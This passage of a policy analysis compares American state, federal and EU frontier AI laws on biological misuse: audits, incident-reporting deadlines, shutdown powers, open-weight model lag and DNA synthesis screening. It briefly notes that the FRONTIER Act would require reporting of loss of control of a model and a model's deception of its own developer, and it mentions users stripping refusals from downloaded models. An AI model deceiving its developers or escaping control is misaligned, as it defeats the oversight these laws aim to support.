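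A separate test would show whether a strict rule affects a model's safeguards outside its jurisdiction. Testers could send the same harmless stand-ins for dangerous questions, on the same day, from accounts in Paris, Sacramento and a country with no frontier AI law. Identical results would show that the developer uses one standard, but not why. Repeating the test before and after a known legal deadline would help explain the reason. The Illinois audit duty begins in January 2028, so testers who started now could collect about a year of results before it applies.

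## Whether later laws raise or lower the standard

A strict rule can also spread when other legislatures copy it. Supporters of state regulation hope that each new law will build on the last, so that standards rise and seldom fall. Three provisions appear in enough bills to test this: outside audits, deadlines for reporting incidents, and duties or powers to stop a dangerous model.

The table starts with California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener wrote before SB 53, and ends with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026.

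| Text | Outside audit | Incident deadline | Stopping a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Yes | 72 hours | Developer must be able to shut it down |
| RAISE as introduced, March 2025 | Yearly | 72 hours | Ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
| RAISE as passed, June 2025 | None | 72 hours | Same ban |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | None | 15 days | None |
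| RAISE as amended, March 2026 | None | 72 hours | None |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Every six months | 15 days | None |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | Yearly from 2028 | 72 hours | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yearly, with ongoing checks on the largest companies | 72 hours | Federal emergency power |

### Audits

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier AI. It came out in June 2025 and recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 the next month but removed it before the final vote.

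New York dropped its audit requirement even earlier. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE bill as introduced in March, required an audit every year. The text that the Senate passed in June had no audit clause, so legislators gave it up months before Governor Hochul negotiated her changes. This contradicts the NYU Stern Center's account that New York first passed the requirement and then quietly stripped it under heavy industry influence.

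Illinois then revived the clause in nearly the same words. Both versions call for a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". Illinois added rules on independence, under which neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The Illinois version is weaker in one respect, because it lets the developer redact the copy that officials see, whereas New York's attorney general could have asked for the full report.

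For biological safeguards, the rest of the statute matters more than the audit clause. In both the New York and Illinois texts, the auditor checks compliance with the section that contains the clause. New York's section also required "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of mass harm, including from biological weapons, and banned deployment of a model that would create such a risk. An auditor could hardly have signed off on compliance without judging whether the biological filters were good enough. The Illinois section has neither duty, so under nearly the same clause the auditor checks whether the company kept its own promises.

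The federal proposals would go further than Illinois. Under the June draft, licensed verifiers would judge every six months whether a developer had reduced risk adequately. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit of large developers and ongoing assessment of the very largest, roughly five companies. Outside verification has advanced less in other states. Virginia considered licensing verifiers but settled for a study, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A Michigan bill would require an audit but is far from final approval. A New York bill of May 2026 would require outside verifiers, restoring what the state's legislators dropped a year earlier.

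### Incident deadlines

Lawmakers have tended to return to the stricter deadline for reporting incidents. California's SB 1047 had a 72-hour deadline, which SB 53 relaxed to 15 days. New York kept 72 hours while copying most of California's text, and Illinois followed New York. The first federal draft used California's 15 days, but the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks later, used 72 hours. In between, Illinois enacted its law and the Hugging Face attack became public, and either could explain the change.

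A short deadline helps only if the developer must report the event. New York's June 2025 text covered theft of model weights and "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls", among other events. It required a report even if nobody was hurt, as long as the event clearly showed an increased risk of mass harm. If a user got serious help with enhancing a virus but harmed nobody, the June text would probably have given the developer three days to tell the state, while the amended text ordinarily requires no report. The amended text keeps the strict deadline but no longer covers most of the near misses that the June text did.

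The FRONTIER Act would bring some of these back by requiring developers to report unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model's deception of its own developer, even if no one has been injured. A failed biological filter is not among those three, so the virus case would probably still go unreported.

### Stopping a dangerous model

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, along with modified versions of it. CSIS describes this "kill switch" as one of the bill's most controversial provisions and says it went well beyond anything negotiators considered for the EU's AI Act. None of the later state bills that CSIS compares includes it. New York's deployment ban was more useful for biology because it would have applied before anyone could misuse the model, but the 2026 amendment removed it.

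The FRONTIER Act would instead give the decision to the federal government. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that a catastrophic risk is imminent. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewing it would require a new finding. Fines could reach $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

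This would be the strongest enforcement power in any of the American texts since SB 1047, but it would do only part of what New York's ban would have done. An order can stop a model from giving further help, but it can't take back instructions a user has already saved or weights people have already downloaded. The Secretary also has to hear about the danger in time. Only the largest companies' verifiers would have to refer a risk to the Secretary, and they would have 72 hours to do so. Other developers' incident reports would go to an official with no duty to pass them on. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

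### Weaker than the bills, stronger than the earlier laws

Whether the standard has only risen depends on the starting point. The final laws are much weaker than the bills legislators first wrote. New York, for example, sharply reduced its maximum fine for a first violation within a year. Under the March 2025 bill, a hypothetical developer that had spent $1 billion on computing to train its frontier models could have been fined 5% of that sum, or $50 million. The June version capped the fine at $10 million. The amendment cut it to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster notes, and Illinois copied the lower figure. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), some safety advocates complained that the amendments considerably watered down the act.

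However, each new state law has added something that existing laws lacked. New York shortened California's reporting deadline and created a new office. Illinois kept the deadline and added the audit. To judge whether people are better protected than before, it is more useful to compare a new law with existing laws than with a bill that never took effect, such as RAISE as passed in June 2025.

The New York amendment also broadened the law. It replaced the threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries with California's threshold of more than 50, so the law covers smaller biological attacks, and it added loss of control to the list of risks. But it dropped the June text's coverage of distilled models, which developers make by training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Such a model could keep much of the larger one's knowledge of virology with a fraction of the computing power. CSIS thinks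 the dropped clause might not have covered small, powerful models made in other ways.

Three state laws are a small sample, and AI laws can also be weakened after enactment. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a lighter one in 2026. The original law mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so the change is weak evidence about rules on pathogens. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes a wider retreat, in which governors vetoed or otherwise derailed ambitious bills, including attempts to hold developers accountable for bias, and legislators came back with narrower ones.

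The next state laws could lower the standard. According to CSIS, a Massachusetts bill gives developers 15 days to report most incidents and makes audits optional, while a Michigan bill requires an audit but lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents. Both bills predate the Illinois law, so their sponsors may still revise them. If Massachusetts passed its bill unchanged, its law would be weaker than Illinois's on both incident reporting and audits.

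Later laws have not narrowed the gap in coverage of smaller, specialised models. In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, and warned that smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. This was a good objection for biology, since a specialised tool for designing viral genomes may need far less computing power than a chatbot. Yet SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold, and New York and Illinois copied it. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to alert the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but legislators removed that provision.

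### What the leading developers will accept

CSIS found that only laws close to industry practice passed, and it doubts that the EU exported its rules to the states. It attributes the resemblance between EU and state rules to "coevolution", in which many of the same people and companies advised legislators in both places. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the Code and the California expert report. The American compute threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

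The Illinois audit requirement fits this account poorly because it went beyond established practice. Trade groups that opposed it, including NetChoice, argued that certified auditors and agreed methods did not yet exist. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that specialist firms and large accounting companies could do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

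OpenAI and Anthropic did consent to the audit. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* that both companies hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital, and backed the bill. This was a large shift for OpenAI, which only a month earlier had supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, that experts described to Fortune (2026) as a markedly weak approach to liability for a catastrophe.

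Moore's sources say the industry most wants a single federal law, but prefers matching state laws to a patchwork. Large developers therefore have a reason to accept an extra duty if the rest of the text stays the same. Schweikert (2026) writes in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that legislators modelled SB 315 on the New York and California laws "at the urging of industry lobbyists", to set a de facto national standard.

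The same bargain limits how much a state can add. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois Senate, had sponsored an earlier bill that also covered chatbots' risks to children. She switched to SB 315 after negotiations identified what she called "recommendations and red lines". Anthropic had supported the stricter version in the House, so not all companies have the same red lines.

The states therefore seem to be converging on a standard that the leading developers will accept. In 2026 that standard was somewhat stricter than what the companies already did, and much weaker than what SB 1047 or the first RAISE bill would have required. What developers will accept can change quickly, as OpenAI's shift suggests, and the standard could fall as well as rise.

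### The threat of federal override

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". The order also threatened some of the states' federal grants. Hochul signed RAISE eight days later, after agreeing to bring it closer to California's law.

Apart from the timing, there is little reason to think the order weakened New York's law. California's law was itself an obvious target for the task force, so copying it gave New York little legal protection. Pressure from companies would explain a tenfold cut in fines at least as well as the order would.

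Illinois passed SB 315 with nearly unanimous support from both parties, despite the administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Edly-Allen told the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent". By mid-June the White House had given no sign of suing a state over an AI law or withholding money, and such threats tend to lose force when they aren't carried out.

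The prospect of a federal law may have mattered more than the threat of a lawsuit. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). States that expect Congress to replace their laws have a reason to agree on one text, because federal drafters can then adopt it. The June draft closely tracked the three state laws and included audits, which only Illinois legislators had approved at the time. In this way, a state can influence the national standard even if its own law does not last.

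### What this means for biological filters

If states converged on the strictest proposals, legislators would eventually require developers to have adequate safeguards against biological misuse, and someone outside the company would have to judge whether they were adequate. If states instead converge on what leading developers already do or accept, those developers can keep their current filters, and the gain comes from companies with weaker safeguards improving theirs.

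A later law could raise the standard considerably by requiring every company to test for dangerous capabilities. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to threats such as bioterrorism. If attackers seek out the weakest model, requiring the other four to match those three may do more good than improving the best filters further.

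Current state laws let each developer choose its own tests and thresholds. The NYU Stern Center wants other states to set substantive standards for what counts as an adequate safety framework. New York's legislators first proposed roughly this in March 2025.

Illinois's emergency management agency must report to the legislature and the governor by January 2029, and every year after that, with any updates to the law that it recommends. The first audits should be arriving by then. If auditors find that companies complied with promises too vague to test, the agency could recommend that auditors examine the filters directly.

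## Whether developers and users can move to weaker rules

A stricter law protects people from biological misuse only if companies and attackers can't easily avoid it. A developer might relocate, or stay where it is but offer weaker safeguards in places with weaker laws. A would-be attacker might choose a less protected model. All three can look like regulatory arbitrage, but the evidence for each is different, and so is the law that could prevent it.

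### Developers that relocate

Relocating helps a company most when a law's reach depends on where the company does its work. New York's RAISE Act also covers frontier models that a company deploys in the state, so a developer that moved from Manhattan to Texas would still have to obey it as long as it served New Yorkers. The EU's AI Act likewise applies to companies based outside Europe if they put a general-purpose model on the European market.

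To escape a state law that applies to any developer with customers there, a company has to stop serving those customers as well as move its office. If a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns 6% of it in New York, leaving that market would cost it $30 million in revenue each year. Ten violations in one year, fined at New York's maximum rates of $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one, would cost $28 million. Leaving would make sense only if compliance were very expensive or the state's customers were very unprofitable.

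In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI has since signed the EU Code. The International Center for Law & Economics warns of "compliance arbitrage" and of investment moving to places with lighter regulation, but it names no developer that has moved. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, backed the Illinois bill.

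Relocation could still matter for models that a company never sells. States could do little to regulate a developer that trained a powerful model abroad, used it only there and offered nothing to Americans. This gap matters less for biological misuse, because the public would have no access to the model. The danger would come from an employee or from a thief who copied the weights.

### Weaker safeguards for some customers

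A developer could loosen its filters in countries with weaker laws without relocating, and whether it does depends mainly on cost. For open-weight models, though, safeguards differ less between countries than between people who use the developer's own service and people who download the model.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) cautions that Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially on safeguards. Z.ai can add filters to that service for customers in every country, but someone in Paris or Sacramento who downloads the weights gets none of those filters, even though both cities are under strict regimes.

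Some protection stays in a model's weights wherever they are downloaded. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot said it had measured and deliberately reduced its new model's ability to write working software exploits before releasing the weights. A developer could reduce a model's hazardous biology capabilities in a similar way, and everyone who downloaded it would then start from the weaker version. Someone with enough skill and data could train some of the ability back in, so this would make misuse harder but not impossible.

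### Users who choose a less protected model

For someone who wants help with a pathogen, the obvious alternative to a well-protected model is an open-weight model that is nearly as capable. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed models therefore roughly measures how long a closed model's safeguards can keep a new capability out of reach.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay on an index of general capability. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out. Amazon's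 Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put the gap at roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may overstate open-weight models' abilities. Three months is probably near the short end of the range for skills that are hard to train using published questions.

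None of these figures measures biology separately. CAISI did test how models respond to sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered them much more often and in more detail than the American models, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the comparison. CAISI treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse an open-weight model, because people who run one themselves can remove its refusals.

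SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risk, reached a harsher conclusion. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks. The model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. This suggests that Z.ai set few limits on biology requests, though a refusal rate of zero is not damning in itself because a model should help with many such tasks.

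By June 2026, about a year after Anthropic and OpenAI introduced stricter biological safeguards, anyone could download a model that CAISI considered roughly as capable as GPT-5.2, which is newer than the models those safeguards first covered. If general capability is a fair guide to biological capability, a level of biological capability that both companies had thought needed safeguards was now available without them.

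CAISI's biology test recorded whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct, and detailed but wrong advice could waste an attacker's time. Government testers have also published more about hacking than about biology. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a stronger model than GLM-5.2 but concentrates on cyber, and UK AISI also used cyber tasks when it compared leading open-weight models with closed ones. It is much less certain how much the best open-weight models of late 2026 could help a novice with biology than how well they can write code.

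Running these models also takes a lot of hardware. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, roughly the combined memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Few attackers own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it or use a company that runs the model for customers. Such a company could check accounts and filter requests, but no state frontier law requires it to. CSIS notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers, whereas California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered compute providers too. Such controls would become less effective as smaller models improve, because people can run those on much cheaper machines.

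### Gaps that one American rule would leave open

The arbitrage argument blames fragmentation for weak spots in the law, but most of the weak spots that matter for biology have other causes.

| Gap | Does fragmentation cause it? | Would one US rule close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Duties that exist in one state but not another | Yes | Yes, at whatever level Congress chose |
| Developers that serve only states without a frontier law | Yes | Yes |
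| Foreign developers that sell to Americans | No | Partly, by threatening their access to the market |
| Foreign open-weight models that people have already downloaded | No | No |
| Companies or models below the legal thresholds | No | Only if Congress set different thresholds |
| Specialised biological models | No | Only if Congress wrote a rule for them |

Z.ai shows how several gaps can protect the same company. An American court would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign developer with no staff or assets in the country. Even if it could, few of the states' duties would apply, because CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, well below their $500 million threshold. CAISI also says this revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, it would reach $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028, so Z.ai would not count as a large frontier developer until 2029. Yet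 investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026. A federal law that copied the states' definitions would have the same gap.

The revenue threshold sensibly protects small companies, which can't afford large compliance teams. But it works badly for biology because the harm a model can do doesn't depend on its developer's income, and a company that gives away the weights of a very capable model may earn little from it. Congress could keep the threshold for paperwork and drop it for capability tests.

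The compute threshold of 10^26 operations leaves a similar gap. As methods improve, developers can build more capable models with less computing power, so a future model might give dangerous help and still fall below the threshold. The EU narrows this gap with a lower threshold and by letting the AI Office designate smaller models, a power no American state regulator has.

Specialised biological models fall even further outside these rules. Evo 2, an open model from the Arc Institute in California, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the product of these two numbers, which gives 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12), or about 2 × 10^24 operations. That is about a fiftieth of the American threshold and a fifth of the European one. A threshold low enough to include Evo 2 would also include many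 ordinary chatbots, and laws that cover only general-purpose models would still exclude Evo 2.

Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data as a precaution against misuse, though no law required them to. Few other developers seem to have gone as far. One survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Among the highest-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and more than half of those were fully open source. Many of these tools require expertise, so they are less useful to a novice than a chatbot is, but a general-purpose model that can operate specialised software could narrow that difference.

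A rule for biological AI tools would have to be based on their capabilities or their training data. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats biological data and biological AI tools as separate problems from general-purpose models. A single federal law on frontier models could replace three state laws without regulating biological data or biological AI tools.

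### What DNA suppliers show about moving to weaker rules

The closest existing comparison for AI safeguards is the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Someone who uses a model's advice to make a pathogen may order DNA from a supplier, which makes the requested sequence and ships it. Careful suppliers screen orders first, by comparing them with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. If a supplier refuses a dangerous order, the customer can try another supplier in a country that doesn't require screening.

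On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy that takes full effect in October 2027. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that anyone who takes federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with tools that a federal agency has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years.

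The policy does not cover private laboratories and individuals who take no federal money. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but it could also keep two standards. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, quotes the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall's further objection that the policy applies only inside the United States.

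Other governments mostly rely on guidance and export controls. In October 2024 the United Kingdom published screening guidance for all UK suppliers and users of synthetic nucleic acids, including resellers and makers of benchtop machines that print DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes it as similar to the American guidance, with identity checks on every order. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* reports that the EU has export controls and biosafety rules but no fully harmonised duty to screen. The European Commission proposed such a duty in its Biotech Act of December 2025. China has a general biosecurity law, in place since 2021, and export controls on listed biological materials, but neither is a dedicated screening law.

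Export controls partly cover orders from abroad, the case that worries people about arbitrage. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* says that suppliers in more than 50 countries have to screen to comply with them. But these laws punish a supplier only for shipping dangerous material to a foreign customer without a licence, so they leave out domestic orders. India, for example, has 31 companies that make DNA to order, the third-highest number after the United States with 111 and China with 77. *India's DNA synthesis landscape* finds that these companies have no duty to screen domestic orders or customers.

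NTI estimates that members of an industry consortium who screen orders voluntarily hold about 80% of the world market, so around one order in five probably goes unscreened. This is a rough estimate, since some companies outside the consortium may also screen. Market share is a poor guide to how many suppliers an attacker could try. If two large suppliers filled 80 of every 100 orders and screened them all, while eight small ones filled the other 20 and screened none, an attacker could still choose among eight companies that don't screen.

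For this reason, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a target based on the share of suppliers rather than the share of sales. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. According to Longterm Wiki, the nonprofit IBBIS has mapped over 700 suppliers in 81 countries and found that more than 500 of them need to screen to be sure of complying with local policy. Monrad and colleagues also warn that AI and new laboratory techniques have made some current screening inadequate on its own, so even universal screening would need regular improvement.

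IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* adds the goal of making suppliers' practices uncertain enough that an attacker can't easily tell which ones might let an order through. This would be much harder to achieve for AI. A suspicious DNA order carries some risk because the supplier may report the customer to the police, but someone who runs a downloaded model can try as many questions as they like in private. An attacker can therefore find the weakest supplier more easily in AI than in DNA synthesis, which makes the arbitrage argument stronger for AI.

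### A national rule or an international minimum

Under the weakest-link model, a US rule helps only if it covers the model an attacker would choose. In December 2026, that could easily be a Chinese open-weight model. If Congress barred Amazon from releasing Ergo's successor until it passed a biological safety test, an attacker could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is already more capable than Ergo. The weakest-link argument therefore supports an international minimum standard much more than it supports a single national rule.

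A national rule can also influence foreign suppliers that want access to the country's market. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks that American market-access rules could spread DNA screening abroad without a treaty. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening by every supplier selling to US customers. A Chinese supplier would then have to screen American orders or lose them. It could still skip screening for customers at home, though it might screen all orders if using one standard were cheaper.

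Market pressure has less effect on open-weight models than on DNA companies. A DNA company has to ship a product and get paid, whereas people can download an open-weight model without paying its developer. The United States could impose legal duties on American companies that host foreign models. It could also threaten developers' paid services, which would probably influence a company such as Z.ai that wants to grow, but it couldn't recall copies that people already have.

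An international minimum for open-weight models would have to apply before release. At its core, it could require developers to test the model for biological capability with its refusals removed, have someone outside the company check the result, and withhold the weights or remove the capability if the risk is too high. A revenue threshold would make little sense here. China would have to agree, and it has a reason to, because an epidemic that began with a Chinese model could reach China as easily as anywhere else. Moonshot's decision to limit its model's hacking ability suggests that at least one Chinese developer accepts the principle.

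An international AI standard without enforcement would probably leave countries with uneven rules, as has happened with DNA synthesis screening. DNA suppliers have had an international screening standard, ISO 20688-2, since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that it does not oblige any country to adopt it. Some governments require screening, some rely on guidance, and others have no framework.

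National rules are still worth having in the meantime. Some would-be attackers will use whichever chatbot they already know, and stronger safeguards at the largest American companies can stop them. Even a three-month lag before a new capability becomes freely available gives defenders some time to prepare. Neither benefit requires identical rules everywhere. A shared minimum would strengthen the weakest supplier's safeguards while leaving any government free to require more, so the weakest-link argument is no reason to lower the strictest rule.

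## Whether many regulators can judge biological safeguards

Any minimum standard, national or international, needs officials who can tell a good biological filter from a bad one. Suppose a system card reports that a model's filters blocked 95% of dangerous requests. A biologist has to check that the test requests sought information a real attacker would need. A model evaluator has to check that the testers tried hard enough to get round the filters. Intelligence on what terrorists or hostile governments are attempting would help in choosing which pathogens the tests should cover, but much of it is classified. An official who finds the test too weak also needs the legal power to demand a better one.

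Some questions about a developer are much easier to answer.

| Question | What an official needs | Who can pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the developer published its safety framework and test summaries? | A lawyer and a checklist | All three states |
| Did it run the biological tests it promised? | Internal records, an auditor or a whistleblower | State attorneys general, Illinois auditors from 2028, the EU's AI Office |
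| Would its filters stop a trained virologist? | Biologists, evaluators and access to the model | The AI Office; the US and UK testing centres if the developer agrees |

State laws mostly require companies to publish information and keep their promises, so doubts about the states' expertise are partly about a job the states don't have. For example, a lawyer for the state of California doesn't need to know virology to show that a company skipped a test it had promised to run.

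Still, enforcing a disclosure law sometimes requires a biologist. The state may need one to notice that a company has misled the public by understating how much its model helps with a pathogen. After an attack, a developer could also invoke the exclusion for publicly available information by arguing that everything its model told the attacker was already in published papers. The state would then need someone who understood those papers well enough to contest the claim. It could hire an outside expert for the case, as California's Department of Justice expected to do.

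### Powers, staff and money

California divides AI oversight among several bodies. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the enacted text of SB 53, has the Office of Emergency Services collect incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. The law explicitly lets the office write regulations only to recognise federal incident-reporting rules, so the office can't set a minimum standard for a biological test. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties.

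New York has given its regulator broader powers, but the office is very new. It sits inside the Department of Financial Services, which oversees banks and insurers. It got its first full-time employee in September, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Governor Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", but developers would probably reply that a power to implement a disclosure law doesn't go that far.

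In Illinois, the emergency management agency and the attorney general share the work, and the Act gives neither a general power to write rules. Illinois, like New York, charges large developers for the cost of administering its law, so either state could in principle hire biologists at the companies' expense.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal position. The AI Act lets it demand documents, request access to a model, run its own evaluations and appoint independent experts. It also receives the detailed test results that the Code requires signatories to submit.

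The US and UK testing centres have the opposite problem from the states. They employ specialists but depend on companies' cooperation. The US centre, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes a chemistry and biology team that runs national security evaluations. The team also studies models that predict and design biological molecules, which the frontier laws don't cover. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads only unclassified evaluations but works with the intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense. No state office has a comparable arrangement under its frontier law.

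CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). California's justice department had expected to spend about $2 million a year enforcing an earlier version of SB 53. The federal centre therefore has more money than a state enforcement team, but not vastly more, and its budget must also cover cybersecurity and foreign models.

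### Auditors whom the companies choose and pay

Bullock thinks the gap between federal and state capacity is much wider than these budgets suggest. He argues that serious AI regulation may become necessary within a few years, that building the expertise takes more than a few months, and that only the federal government has the resources and the constitutional role to do it. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, has decades of practice in writing detailed rules for complex industries. He doubts that a New York financial regulator could regulate California software companies as rigorously, even with the power to write rules.

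Bullock's main example is the Illinois audit. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have "demonstrated competence". He says these phrases can't guarantee a working system without a regulator to spell out what they mean. The developer also hires and pays its own auditor, so he expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, until little except the uncertain threat of a lawsuit discourages a company from hiring an auditor who will approve anything.

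The Illinois General Assembly anticipated part of this problem by banning financial ties and payment that depends on the audit's result. But an auditor also wants to be hired again. Suppose, hypothetically, that a firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the client for five years. A harsh report in the first year would not affect that year's fee, but it would put the next $8 million at risk. If only five companies need such audits, the firm also risks losing a fifth of its potential clients.

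The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days. The report describes the method and carries the lead auditor's signature, so outside experts could criticise a superficial audit, which gives the auditor some reason to be careful. This check is weaker for biology, because the developer can redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Readers may need those details to tell whether the auditor examined the filters closely.

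State officials have much the same difficulty. The auditor can see unredacted material, but the developer must give officials only a redacted report. The Act gives officials no routine right to the unredacted report. Legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one, because the Act exempts any copy they hold from public-records requests. The developer must keep the unredacted report, and the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

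Bullock's example is better evidence of a flaw in the Illinois law than of a limit on what states can do. Illinois could let its agency choose the auditor and bill the developer. It could also license auditors, which is roughly what Bullock likes about the federal draft. But an agency without biologists might not know which auditors deserve a licence, and that is the harder part of his objection. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights rejects the trade groups' complaint that qualified auditors don't exist yet. The audit duty begins almost a year and a half after the governor signed the law, which gives firms time to prepare but doesn't ensure that they will hire virologists.

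### Federal expertise under political control

Bullock admits that his argument depends on the Commerce Department doing a decent job, and notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. CAISI's recent history makes this dependence a serious weakness. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and NIST's director took over supervision. At the end of September, none of the centre's six teams was hiring, and in November ABC News reported that it still had no permanent leader.

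The centre's independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to two White House officials. Critics quoted by ABC News fear the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

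CAISI has also published less. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) announced the Republican senator's letter on 30 June, and ABC News wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. It did release its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that had come out two weeks before Budd's letter. But state officials who want an independent view of an American model's biological safeguards can't count on CAISI to publish one.

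This may change. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, predicts that the new Democratic majorities in Congress will ask how changes in leadership and staff have affected the centre's capacity and independence. Bullock also makes a reasonable longer-term argument that a weak administration can leave good legal powers for a better one. That supports building federal expertise, but it gives little reassurance about who will check a biological filter in 2027.

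State offices face political pressure too, and an attorney general may prefer cases that win votes. But the three attorneys general answer to different voters than the president does, so a new president doesn't change the priorities of all three.

### Hazardous details in several offices

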